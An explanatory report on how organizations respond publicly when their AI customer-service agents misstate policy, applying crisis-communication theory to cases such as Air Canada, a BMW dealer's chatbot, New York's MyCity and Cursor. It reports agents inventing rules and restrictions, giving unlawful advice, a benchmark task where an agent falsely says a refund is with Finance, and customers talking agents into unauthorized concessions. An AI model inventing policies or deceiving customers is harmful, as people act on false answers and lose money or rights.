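# How organizations should respond publicly when their AI agents misstate policy

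## What can an organization say when its AI agent gets a policy wrong?

Many companies and public bodies use AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that talks with customers or acts for them on the organization's behalf. The most familiar example is the customer-service chatbot. Customers often ask these agents about the organization's rules, such as whether a ticket is refundable, what a delivery costs or how long a warranty lasts. Sometimes the agent answers with a rule, price or entitlement that does not exist. By the time anyone at the organization notices, the customer may have acted on the answer, believing it was true.

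The organization can disown the answer by denying responsibility for what its agent said, or it can publicly accept the error as its own. In either case, it can choose whether to honor the answer by giving the customer what the agent promised, even if no such policy exists. Researchers in crisis communication, the branch of public relations that deals with threats to an organization's reputation, have compared choices like these for decades. But they mostly studied accidents, product recalls and misconduct, and their main theories predate today's chatbots.

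A single wrong answer usually leads to no more than a complaint. In *Parameters for Crisis Communication*, the communication scholar W. Timothy Coombs (2010) cites his earlier definition of a crisis as an unpredictable, major threat that can do harm "if handled improperly". One misquoted refund becomes that kind of threat when the transcript spreads online, or when the organization discovers that the agent gave hundreds of people the same answer. Under Coombs's definition, the harm depends partly on how the organization responds.

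### How an agent comes to state a rule that does not exist

A language model produces plausible text, and a plausible refund rule is easy to produce because thousands of companies have published one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) traced such guesses to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns from a huge body of text, which gives it little to go on for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They calculated that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most of the tests developers aim to do well on give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining.

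A company's refund rule is an arbitrary fact too, and often it is missing from the model's training data rather than just rare there. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that organizations hold internal knowledge that never entered that data.

Customers get little warning when an AI agent's answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, but the unhedged ones were still wrong 40.2% of the time, compared with 64.0% for hedged answers. The study also included questions that left out something the answer depended on, much as a customer might ask about "my ticket" without naming the fare. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers to these questions stated an assumption or noted the gap.

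Organizations connect their AI agents to company documents and databases so that the agents look up answers instead of guessing. If the connection is weak, the answers are out of date. Testing in early 2026 found that Olive, the shopping assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, gave wrong prices for basic items. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, explained in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) that a model has no access to current prices unless someone connects it to live data. Gal was diagnosing the problem from outside the company, but such systems commonly fail this way.

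Giving an agent the right documents doesn't ensure that it applies them correctly either. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated customers of a fictional bank with 698 policy and product documents. A task needed 18.6 documents on average and counted as solved only if the bank's records ended up correct. The best agent solved about 25.5% of the tasks. When the researchers supplied the right documents, so that the agent didn't have to search, the best score was still only 39.7%. Models have improved since, and the current leader on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max, scores 51.3%. A failed task may involve a wrong action and no misstatement, but an agent that applies the wrong rule will presumably often tell the customer the wrong rule too.

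Sometimes the right document is missing. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) simulates an operations manager at an online retailer who gives a developer company records to use in writing the support agent's policy. Only the manager knows a few of the rules, and the records contradict each other on others. An agent built from such records could misstate policy while quoting a company document word for word.

### Four kinds of misstatement

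Engineers tend to classify these errors by mechanism. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025), for instance, distinguishes among fabricated or outdated facts, irrelevant answers, and procedures that sound coherent but conflict with how the business works. For a public reply, the mechanism matters less than who was harmed and what they lost.

An agent can tell customers they are owed more than the policy allows, as Air Canada's chatbot did when it described a bereavement refund that the airline did not offer. The customer can then claim what the agent described and use the transcript as evidence. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes tasks in which an agent might answer wrongly to please a customer. In one, a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit, and the agent answers wrongly if it promises the money or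 falsely says it has passed the request to a finance department.

An agent can also be too strict, inventing a restriction or denying a right that the rules grant. The support agent of the software company Cursor, for example, announced a login limit that did not exist. Lists of public cases probably undercount these errors, because a customer who is told she has no claim has little reason to check and may just go away.

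Customers sometimes draw out an agent's misstatements. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, found that customers can talk service agents into concessions nobody authorized, and that airline agents were the easiest to persuade. Manipulation is hard to tell from honest confusion in a transcript. Of the 132 policy cases in *PersonaChatBench* (2026), 12 have a customer whose memory of a fact contradicts the record, and in another 5 the correct action depends on whether the customer keeps pushing. A person who insists that "your colleague already agreed to this" may be lying or may have misunderstood the colleague, so an organization should know which before it publicly accuses a customer of trickery.

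Finally, an agent can be wrong about the law. A tax office's agent can give the wrong filing deadline, or a shop's agent can deny a right of return that a statute guarantees. A shop can't waive a statute the way an airline can waive its own refund rules for one passenger. A taxpayer who relied on the wrong date may still owe a penalty after the tax office apologizes.

### How people look for a cause

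Crisis communication takes its basic psychology from attribution theory, the study of how people explain events. In *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (1985), the psychologist Bernard Weiner proposed that the causes people see behind success and failure share three properties. Locus is whether the cause lies inside or outside the person who acted, stability is whether it lasts, and controllability is whether someone could have done otherwise.

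Reviewing the evidence three decades later, Weiner (2018) concluded that people search for causes most when an outcome is both bad and unexpected, such as a refund refused after a written promise. Their emotional reaction then depends on whether they think the person could control the cause. They get angry at a gifted student who fails because he skipped class, but sympathize with one who fails for lack of aptitude. If they think the cause is stable and will persist, they expect the outcome to happen again.

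It also matters who controls a cause. A student can't control a poor grade from an unfair teacher, but the teacher can. Weiner regards these findings as firmly replicated, but they come largely from studies of exam results and of stigmatized conditions such as obesity, so applying them to a company and its software is an extrapolation.

### Coombs's theory and Benoit's

Coombs's Situational Crisis Communication Theory (SCCT) covers companies but not AI agents. It starts from the claim that the more responsible the public holds an organization for a crisis, the more the crisis damages its reputation. The organization should therefore accept about as much responsibility as the public already assigns to it. SCCT sorts crises into three clusters by how much responsibility the public assigns. Coombs originally called the cluster with the most responsibility "intentional", but it includes human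 error, so the later name "preventable" fits better.

| Cluster | Typical events | Responsibility the public assigns | Recommended response with a clean record | Recommended response after similar crises or with a poor reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Natural disaster, false rumor, product tampering | Very weak | Information and concern alone | Diminish |
| Accidental | Equipment failure, technical fault in a product | Low | Diminish | Rebuild |
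| Preventable | Human error, misconduct by management | Strong | Rebuild | Rebuild |

An organization diminishes a crisis by offering an excuse (nobody meant it, or nobody could control it) or by arguing that the harm was small. It rebuilds by apologizing, offering compensation, or both. SCCT also includes deny responses, in which the organization claims that there is no crisis, attacks the accuser, or blames an outside person or group, which Coombs calls scapegoating. He reserves denial mainly for rumors and for challenges to an organization's conduct that the organization can refute. Bolstering only supplements the other responses, and involves reminding people of past good works, praising customers, or saying that the organization is a victim too.

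Coombs holds that before an organization attends to its reputation, it must tell people how to protect themselves, express concern, and explain what it is doing to prevent a repeat.

Apologizing every time to be safe has drawbacks. Apologies and compensation cost money, and in the experiments behind SCCT, a full apology for an accident protected reputation no better than an excuse combined with concern and information. An unnecessarily large gesture can backfire because people infer that the event was worse than they had thought. These findings are about reputation and don't settle what the organization owes the customer.

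The last column of the table matters a good deal for AI agents. A history of similar crises, or a record of treating people badly, leads the public to hold an organization more responsible, and an accident can then threaten its reputation as much as a preventable crisis would. For example, when Woolworths' Olive quoted wrong prices, Australia's competition regulator had already begun proceedings against the company over allegedly misleading discounts. Gal argued that this made the errors harder to dismiss as an isolated glitch.

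People may even judge an organization by other firms' AI failures. Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, argue that people see AI systems as much alike, so they treat one firm's technical failure as evidence about another firm's system. They base this on cases and earlier research, not their own experiment. If they are right, few organizations that deploy a chatbot start with an entirely clean record.

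William Benoit's image repair theory overlaps with much of Coombs's. Wikipedia's *Crisis communication* lists its five general strategies as denial, evading responsibility, reducing offensiveness, corrective action and mortification, which means admitting fault and asking forgiveness. Benoit meant the list for analyzing cases and gave no rule for matching a strategy to a situation, which Coombs set out to provide. They also classify some responses differently. Benoit treats corrective action as a separate strategy, while Coombs counts it as part of what an organization owes people in any crisis. Benoit treats compensation as a way to make the act less offensive, while Coombs groups it with apology, among the responses through which an organization appears to take responsibility. Benoit's classification makes it easier to see how a company could compensate a customer without admitting fault.

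### Accident or preventable error?

SCCT puts technical error in the accidental cluster and human error in the preventable one. That distinction works tolerably for a burst pipe and a careless operator. When an AI agent invents a refund rule, the event looks like a technical error because a machine produced the false statement. But people at the organization chose to let a machine answer questions about refunds, picked the supplier, decided which documents to connect, wrote the instructions, and read or didn't read the transcripts. They could have done any of these things differently, and in Weiner's scheme that is what makes people angry.

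Outsiders can rarely tell which decision was at fault, or whether any was. Woolworths' assistant, Olive, quoted wrong prices and also talked to shoppers about its "mother". Woolworths' account suggests that someone had scripted the "mother" remarks years earlier, and that the system used them when a customer typed what looked like a birthdate. The wrong prices suggested a weak data connection. Shoppers had no way to know that the two problems had different causes.

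An organization may also have intended the wrong answer, and the customer can't tell this from the chatbot's reply. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, the operator instructs its agent never to tell customers that a refund was denied, and to say instead that the request is with Finance. An agent that obeys will state a falsehood, and under SCCT the organization has then committed a misdeed.

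The kind of misstatement also affects which SCCT cluster the crisis belongs to. If a customer tricked the agent, the closest match is product tampering, which is in the victim cluster. But the public may still ask why the agent had the power to grant what the customer wanted.

A less obvious problem arises when an organization blames a stable cause, one that is likely to persist. If a company says "We had loaded last year's price list," a reader can believe that it has fixed the problem. "AI sometimes makes mistakes" sounds more modest, but it encourages people to expect more errors because the cause is lasting. Woolworths shows customers a warning of roughly that sort when they open Olive.

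There is some direct evidence that people disagree about whom to blame. In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) showed 58 American consumers a news report about a service company's chatbot failure and asked who was responsible. The consumers did not agree on whether it was the company, the chatbot, its developer or the customers. The study was small, and the news report included arguments for blaming each of the four, which contributed to the disagreement. However, real news coverage also often presents several parties as possibly responsible.

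Prahl and Goh (2021), in *"Rogue Machines" and Crisis Communication*, studied how companies respond publicly when AI fails and saw an emerging strategy of exploiting uncertainty over who is accountable. One form of this strategy is mirroring, in which the company blames the failure on the public's misuse of the system. In SCCT's terms, the company is scapegoating the customer.

### One refund, five replies

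Take an invented airline whose cheapest fare is non-refundable. A passenger with a $380 ticket at that fare falls ill and asks the airline's agent whether she can get her money back. The agent answers that the airline refunds any ticket if the passenger cancels a day ahead and sends a doctor's note. No such rule exists. She cancels and sends the note, an employee refuses the refund, and she posts the transcript. A reporter calls. The airline's spokesperson could give any of these replies:

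| Choice | Public reply | In SCCT | In image repair theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | "We have never offered refunds on this fare, and we did not promise one to this passenger." | Deny (denial) | Denial |
| Blame the AI | "The chatbot came up with that answer by itself, and the airline is not responsible for it." | Deny (scapegoat) | Denial (shifting the blame) |
| Explain | "Our chatbot did not have the current fare rules, and nobody here meant to mislead anyone." | Diminish (excuse) | Evading responsibility |
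| Apologize | "We gave this passenger wrong information, that was our mistake, and we are sorry." | Rebuild (apology) | Mortification |
| Apologize and pay | "We gave this passenger wrong information, we are sorry, and we are refunding her $380 today." | Rebuild (apology and compensation) | Mortification, with compensation to reduce offensiveness |

The denial would be the right reply to a forged screenshot. Here the transcript is real, and half of the sentence is false.

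Blaming the AI does not fit well in SCCT, because Coombs defines a scapegoat as a person or group outside the organization. A supplier or a customer fits that definition better than the airline's own chatbot on its website. Blaming the chatbot works as scapegoating only if the public agrees that it is an outsider.

Saying that the chatbot lacked the current fare rules is meant to excuse the error, but readers will wonder whose job it was to supply those rules. The detail that makes the excuse believable also points to a cause that was inside the airline and controllable, though temporary.

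Both apologies accept the error, but only the one with the refund honors what the agent said. The passenger may care more about that than about the wording, since she relied on the answer when she gave up her ticket.

Under SCCT, the recommended reply depends almost entirely on how the public classifies the error. If people see a technical fault at an airline with a good record, an explanation should be enough, and an apology would add little protection. If they see a preventable error, or remember an earlier one, the airline should apologize or offer compensation. Neither case calls for denial or for blaming the chatbot.

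All five replies also fail to tell other passengers the actual rule and whether the agent is still getting it wrong, which Coombs would put first. Those passengers need to know because they may have had the same answer from the agent, and some may be about to cancel. The airline should also settle on one account before it speaks, because Coombs's guidelines warn against mixing denial with excuses or apologies. If it blames the chatbot first, a later apology will be less effective.

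## What happened when organizations disowned what their agents said?

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a Canadian passenger about a refund that the airline did not offer, and the airline refused to pay it. The passenger took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. The tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), shows that what the airline argued once it faced a claim differed a good deal from what it had first told the passenger.

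### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people traveling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot said that passengers who needed to fly immediately, or had "already travelled", could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

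The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the airline's website. That page correctly said that the bereavement policy did not cover requests made after the trip, contradicting the answer Moffatt had received.

Relying on the chatbot, Moffatt bought a flight out for $794.98 and, five days later, a flight back for $845.38 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). By Moffatt's account, an airline employee had said on the phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned applying for it afterwards. Moffatt applied on November 17 and was still exchanging emails with the airline in February.

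That month Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still didn't refund the difference in fares. It offered a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, which Moffatt did not accept.

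Air Canada at first admitted the chatbot's error to Moffatt but refused to honor the answer. It disowned the chatbot only after Moffatt filed a claim for $880. In what the tribunal called a boilerplate response, the airline denied "each and every" allegation. It argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure for bereavement fares, that terms in its tariff (its contract with passengers) protected it, and that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said.

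That last argument made the case famous, though it is known mostly in the tribunal's words. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that the airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers then wrote, "In effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity", which would make the chatbot, not the airline, responsible for the mistake. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission".

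"Separate legal entity" is Rivers's paraphrase of what Air Canada's argument amounted to, not a quotation from the airline. Retellings can easily drop the words "in effect". In the University of Sydney article about Woolworths, for example, Gal wrote that Air Canada "argued the chatbot was a separate legal entity".

This affects how much we can learn from the case about blaming machines. If an airline denies liability for all its agents and servants, the denial covers a check-in clerk as well as a chatbot. That sounds more like a stock contract clause than a theory about software. In Gal's version, the company simply blamed its chatbot. Only the airline's own submission could settle the question.

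Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim. Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. Rivers found that it did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own webpage contradicted the chatbot.
3. It made the statement negligently. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.
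4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
5. The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Rivers rejected the denial in only a few sentences, finding that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The link to the correct page did not change this, because Air Canada never explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. The tariff argument failed because Air Canada described the terms without submitting them, so the case did not test whether such terms could protect a company.

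Rivers based the award on what the trip should have cost. Air Canada supplied no evidence of its actual bereavement fare, so Rivers took the $380 from Moffatt's phone call, added taxes and charges, and arrived at $979.48 for both flights. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36, so the airline owed the $650.88 difference in damages, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, or $812.02 in total. Honoring the chatbot's answer in 2022 would presumably have cost Air Canada about $650. Refusing added $161.14 in interest and fees, plus whatever staff time the dispute took over 15 months.

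The decision drew press coverage even though the sum was tiny. A day later, Daily Hive's *Air Canada ordered to pay customer after airline's chatbot misguided him* (2024) presented it as a win for the customer. The day after that, the legal press focused more on the airline's defense, and Khan (2024) used Rivers's word for it, "remarkable", in the headline *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*.

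### A dealer withdraws its chatbot's offer

In June 2026 CBC News reported a second Canadian dispute, this one over a price. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) retells CBC's account. Zack Giacomelli faced a major repair bill on his 2021 BMW X3 and asked BMW Toronto, the dealership that had sold it to him, to buy it back. He then received texts from "Quinn", who asked about the car and offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his loan. When he asked for slightly more, Quinn proposed meeting at 3:30 that day to settle the deal.

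A salesperson then phoned Giacomelli and explained that Quinn was a chatbot and had made an error, so the offer was not valid. The dealership would pay C$20,000 at most. Giacomelli had not known he was negotiating with software, and according to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026), the chatbot never identified itself as AI. He told CBC that companies replacing employees with AI should honor what the AI says.

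After CBC contacted the dealership, it reinstated the original offer, and Giacomelli accepted immediately. Edelstein's title has the dealer "forced" to pay, but no court was involved. (The $5,000 is the gap of roughly C$7,000 in US dollars.)

The dealership's explanation changed along with its decision. The salesperson had told the customer that the chatbot made a mistake. Scott Shadbolt, the sales manager, told CBC that a human employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake the loan balance for the price the dealership was willing to pay. By Shadbolt's account, the error came partly from within the dealership, and a person could have prevented it. His explanation is also more useful to other customers because it shows what had to change. Carscoops reported that the dealership would now let only human employees present buy-back offers and would tell customers when they were dealing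 with AI. The salesperson may not have known about the colleague's part when making the call, so the first explanation wasn't necessarily evasive.

Nobody tested the dealership's legal position. A lawyer consulted by CBC thought Giacomelli could reasonably believe he had a deal, since the chatbot had booked a meeting to complete it. But an association of Ontario car dealers argued in UCDA's *IS AN AI CHATBOT AN OMVIC SALESPERSON?* that there was no enforceable contract, because Giacomelli's request for more money was a counteroffer, which legally rejects the original offer. The association also pointed out that Ontario law requires a signed written contract, and it thought the dealership paid anyway to undo the bad press. Shadbolt's stated reason was to "do right" by the customer, and both motives could be true.

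Press coverage focused on what the dealership did after the error. CBC's headline, quoted in Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), included the words "BMW revokes buyback offer, blames rogue chatbot", naming the carmaker although one dealership had made the decision. The dealership also had to contend with its trade's reputation. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) opened by describing how little people trust car dealers on prices before mentioning the chatbot. This is roughly what SCCT would predict for an organization with a poor reputation, though one journalist's opening is weak evidence of public opinion.

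### New York City defends its pilot

New York City officials kept the city's chatbot running and never treated it as separate from the city. They admitted some of its errors but gave several reasons not to worry too much about them.

Then-mayor Eric Adams launched New York City's MyCity chatbot in the fall of 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Our Time Press' *Mayor Adams Launches Artificial Intelligence to Improve City Services* quotes his promise that users would get "the accurate and correct information". In March 2024, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, brought up the Air Canada case at a panel discussion and said, "That can't happen to government," according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

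On March 29, The Markup and THE CITY, a local newsroom, published an investigation showing that the chatbot regularly got the law wrong. It told businesses that they could take a cut of workers' tips and refuse cash, and landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. A business that acted on these answers could have broken the law.

At a press conference four days later, a reporter asked Adams why the chatbot was still online. The City of New York's *Transcript* (2024) shows four officials answering in four ways:

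- Adams conceded that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but said that developers have to try technology in the real world to find its faults.
- Maria Torres-Springer, a deputy mayor, said that the chatbot was a pilot and that its website told people not to rely on it for legal advice.
- Fabien Levy, the deputy mayor for communications, complained that many of the journalists' test questions had nothing to do with small business.
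- Ingrid Lewis-Martin, the mayor's chief adviser, said that the reporters should have shared their findings with the city instead of just writing a story.

In SCCT's terms, the first two replies are excuses. Levy's comes close to mirroring, since Levy blamed the failure on how people used the system, and Lewis-Martin's is a mild attack on the accuser. Coombs warned against this kind of mixture. Within a minute or so, a reporter asked whether telling staff about schedule changes wasn't a small business question, and Adams agreed that it was, which undercut Levy's reply. Adams also said he wanted people to "kick the tires", which fit poorly with Lewis-Martin's complaint about the reporters who had done so.

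After the investigation, the city quietly strengthened the warning on the chatbot's website, asking people not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

The errors continued that week. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that, according to the chatbot's answers, an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten. Microsoft, whose cloud service powered the chatbot, said only that it was working with city employees to improve the service. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible".

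Calling the chatbot a pilot implied that the errors were temporary, which would make their cause unstable in Weiner's scheme, but the cause turned out to be stable. When the New York City Comptroller published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* in December 2025, the chatbot had been in beta testing for more than two years, and officials told the auditors that they had no plans to move it out of beta.

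The agency that ran the chatbot also defended it to the auditors with statistics, claiming accuracy above 95% and negative feedback on only about 2.25% of responses. The auditors replied that accuracy for August 2025 would have been between 84.8% and 92.7% if the agency had divided by the number of questions people asked. For the feedback figure, the agency counted everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August, and 70 people rated an answer, 50 of them negatively. The auditors instead reported that 71% of those who responded were unhappy, which is correct but is weak evidence about everyone else, since annoyed people may be more likely to leave a rating.

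The chatbot was still running when Adams, who had defended it, left office. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, singled it out while explaining a $12 billion budget gap, calling it "functionally unusable" and a waste of about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by February 4, with a notice that the "beta test has ended". In July, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) still presented it as a symbol of the previous administration's waste.

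The city's defense did not clearly fail. Adams kept the chatbot running for the rest of his term, and his successor, Mamdani, had political reasons to drop it. But Mamdani's spokesperson said that a member of the transition team had found the chatbot through reporting by The Markup and THE CITY, so the coverage that the city had tried to dismiss in 2024 eventually contributed to the chatbot's end.

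### DPD and the system update

In January 2024, a chatbot run by DPD, a parcel delivery company, misbehaved but did not misstate a policy. Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was trying to trace a missing parcel, and the chatbot could neither help nor connect him to a person. He asked it for a joke, then for a poem about the company's failings, and then got it to swear. Beauchamp posted the exchange online, and *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes it.

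DPD told the press that "an error occurred after a system update" the day before and that it had immediately disabled the AI part of the chat. Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer* has a fuller version of the statement, which adds that DPD had run the AI "successfully for a number of years". The statement is an excuse with some bolstering. That response suits an accident at a company with a clean record reasonably well, because a bad update is a specific, temporary cause that the company can fix. DPD also left the customer out of its statement, although Beauchamp had plainly goaded the chatbot.

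DPD answered the journalists' question about the swearing, but its statement did not resolve Beauchamp's original complaint about his parcel. He told ITV that he had "heard nothing" from the company and knew only that the parcel had gone back, according to the news site TechInformed.

Woolworths' reply about Olive in 2026 was similarly narrow. The company said it had removed the scripted remarks about Olive's "mother" because of customer feedback. The University of Sydney article reports no comparable explanation for the wrong prices, which could have cost shoppers money.

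### How much damage did disowning do?

| Case | Documented consequences | Plausible but unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | An order to pay C$812.02, and critical coverage | Lost bookings or trust |
| BMW Toronto | About C$7,000 more than it meant to pay, new procedures, and critical coverage | Customers' distrust of the dealership or of BMW |
| MyCity | Critical coverage, an unfavorable audit, and removal under a new mayor | Businesses that broke the law on its advice, and lost trust in the city |
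| DPD | A few days without the AI feature, and a viral post | Lost customers or reputation |

The right-hand column lists most of what people mean when they call these cases disasters. OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, asserts that the chatbot's behavior directly harmed DPD's reputation. The entry's summary is labeled "AI generated". Beauchamp's post had more than 25,000 likes when TechInformed wrote about it, but people who enjoy a rude poem about DPD may still use the company. The AI feature seemed to be back online within four days of the post.

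The claims about BMW Toronto have a similar gap. Three months after the story broke, the editorial in Canadian Auto Dealer said it was still circulating among dealers and expressed concern that people would treat it as proof that AI in general cannot be trusted. This is the spillover that Wang and Laufer predicted, but the showroom conversations in the editorial are all imagined.

The harm to the public from MyCity is uncertain too. The journalists found the false answers by testing the chatbot, and readers sent in more. These answers prove that the chatbot gave dangerous advice, but not that any business followed it and paid a fine.

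Even if someone had measured reputations before and after, it would be hard to separate the harm caused by the error from the harm caused by the response. In the Air Canada and BMW cases, the coverage came only after the organization had refused to pay, and the headlines focused on the refusal, which suggests that disowning made things worse. But DPD's story spread before the company had commented, so a chatbot's mistake can attract attention without a refusal. A dealership's chatbot that offered C$7,000 too much for a car might have made the news even if the dealership had paid without objection.

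### The disputes that never become public

These cases became public because somebody was unusually persistent or had a good story. Moffatt kept a screenshot, emailed the airline for months, and brought a claim without a lawyer for C$650.88 in damages. There would probably be no decision if Moffatt had accepted the C$200 coupon, and few people would have heard of Quinn if BMW Toronto had reinstated its offer before CBC got in touch.

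The record leaves out disputes that end quietly, either because the organization pays at the first complaint or because it refuses and the customer gives up. A refusal that saves money rarely leads to a ruling or a news report. So although the organization ended up paying roughly what its chatbot had promised in both of the money disputes above, those cases don't show that refusing never saves money.

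Suppose a company's agent falsely promises $650 to each of 1,000 customers, the company refuses to pay any of them, and 990 give up. The company keeps the $643,500 that its agent promised those 990 customers. At most ten disputes reach the public record, and the company may lose all of them. An outsider who sees only those disputes could conclude that companies reliably lose when they disown what their agents said.

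PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers as making businesses pay for their chatbots' invented answers. That may be a fair account of the disputes that reach them, but it can't show how many customers businesses have turned away without compensation. Counting those customers would require the organizations' own transcripts and refund records. The New York auditors obtained some of the city's internal data on MyCity, but most users had left no sign of whether they believed the answer or acted on it.

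## What happened when organizations accepted the error as their own?

In April 2025, the support agent for Cursor, an AI coding tool, told customers about a rule that did not exist. Cursor's co-founder publicly corrected the error within hours and apologized. This is probably the best-known case of an organization accepting its agent's error as its own, although the apology was narrow and the correction may have been incomplete.

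### Cursor and the one-device rule

Anysphere, the startup that makes Cursor, had annual revenue of $100 million and was in funding talks that would value it at nearly $10 billion, according to *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025). Then Cursor began logging customers out when they switched computers, a nuisance for programmers with one machine at work and another at home.

Customers on Cursor's forum had two explanations for the logouts. In *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, some thought they were a new restriction, and one complained that the company had not mentioned it at the time of purchase. Others suspected a bug. In *[BUG?] Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In*, they found that version 0.48.9 opened more than ten sessions at a single login, while 0.48.7 opened one. A programmer in the *Auto logout* thread found that two windows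 on the same computer could log each other out, which a limit on devices would not explain.

Press accounts give few clock times, but the order of events is fairly clear:

1. A customer who posts on Reddit as BrokenToasterOven asked Cursor's support about the logouts. The answer came in an email signed "Sam", which called them "expected behavior" and described "one device per subscription" as a security feature.
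2. The customer posted about it on Reddit. Other customers called the rule "asinine" and announced that they were canceling. One of them ran ten machines at once and did not want ten subscriptions.
3. About three hours later, Cursor replied in the thread that it had no such policy. Fisher (2025), in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, credits an unnamed representative, but NDTV's *AI Gone Wild* identifies the writer as Michael Truell, the co-founder.
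4. Truell also posted on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. He wrote there that the company had refunded "this user" and that surplus sessions had caused the logouts.
5. By April 19 the story was in Fortune, which asked the company for comment and got no response.

Sam, an AI agent, had told several customers about the same rule, according to The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025).

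The answer did more harm than "we don't know yet" would have, because it made a bug look like a deliberate rule. Customers can expect a company to fix a bug, but a rule will probably last. BrokenToasterOven's parting message accused Cursor of having "taken too much, asked too much, and given us too little", which is a complaint about greed rather than a faulty login system. Weiner's research would predict this anger, since the customers believed Cursor had chosen to lock them out.

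### What Truell apologized for

Truell's reply on Reddit is about 70 words long. He began with the correct rule, as Coombs would, because anyone who had heard from Sam needed to know it. He then named the cause, "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He added that Cursor had recently changed its session security and was investigating whether that had caused the logouts. He also told customers where they could see their active sessions. He apologized last, writing "Apologies about the confusion here."

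Truell apologized for the confusion that resulted, but not for the false answer, the logouts, or letting customers think that Sam was a person. He also wrote "a" rather than "our" support bot, so a strict reader could argue that he never quite accepted the error.

Truell's other statements make that reading hard to defend. By calling the bot "front-line," he placed it within Cursor's own support operation, and he never suggested that anyone else was responsible for its answer. Cursor also traced the logouts to its own security update and fixed them, and eWeek, a technology news site, reported that the company had begun labeling support replies written by AI.

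Accounts differ on how many customers Cursor refunded. Truell mentioned one, while eWeek reported that Cursor had refunded "affected users". Truell's account is safer to rely on because he was describing his own company's payment, and a journalist could easily have turned one refund into several.

Cursor gave up very little by accepting this error, because its agent had invented a restriction that nobody wanted the company to honor. Truell could give customers what they were asking for just by announcing that the agent was wrong. Air Canada's chatbot, by contrast, had described a refund that a customer then wanted.

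### Was there really no such policy?

Truell's correction may have overstated what Cursor allowed. In the *Auto logout* thread, somebody writing as "we" told customers that "you can only use Cursor on one machine at a time", blamed the logouts on recent changes and promised a fix within 24 hours. According to an answer in *Clarification on Device Usage Limits for Cursor Pro Account*, customers could use two or three devices, but using them simultaneously might get the account restricted. In *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously*, a poster called Deanrie wrote that "our system" might treat simultaneous use as abuse and log one of the devices out.

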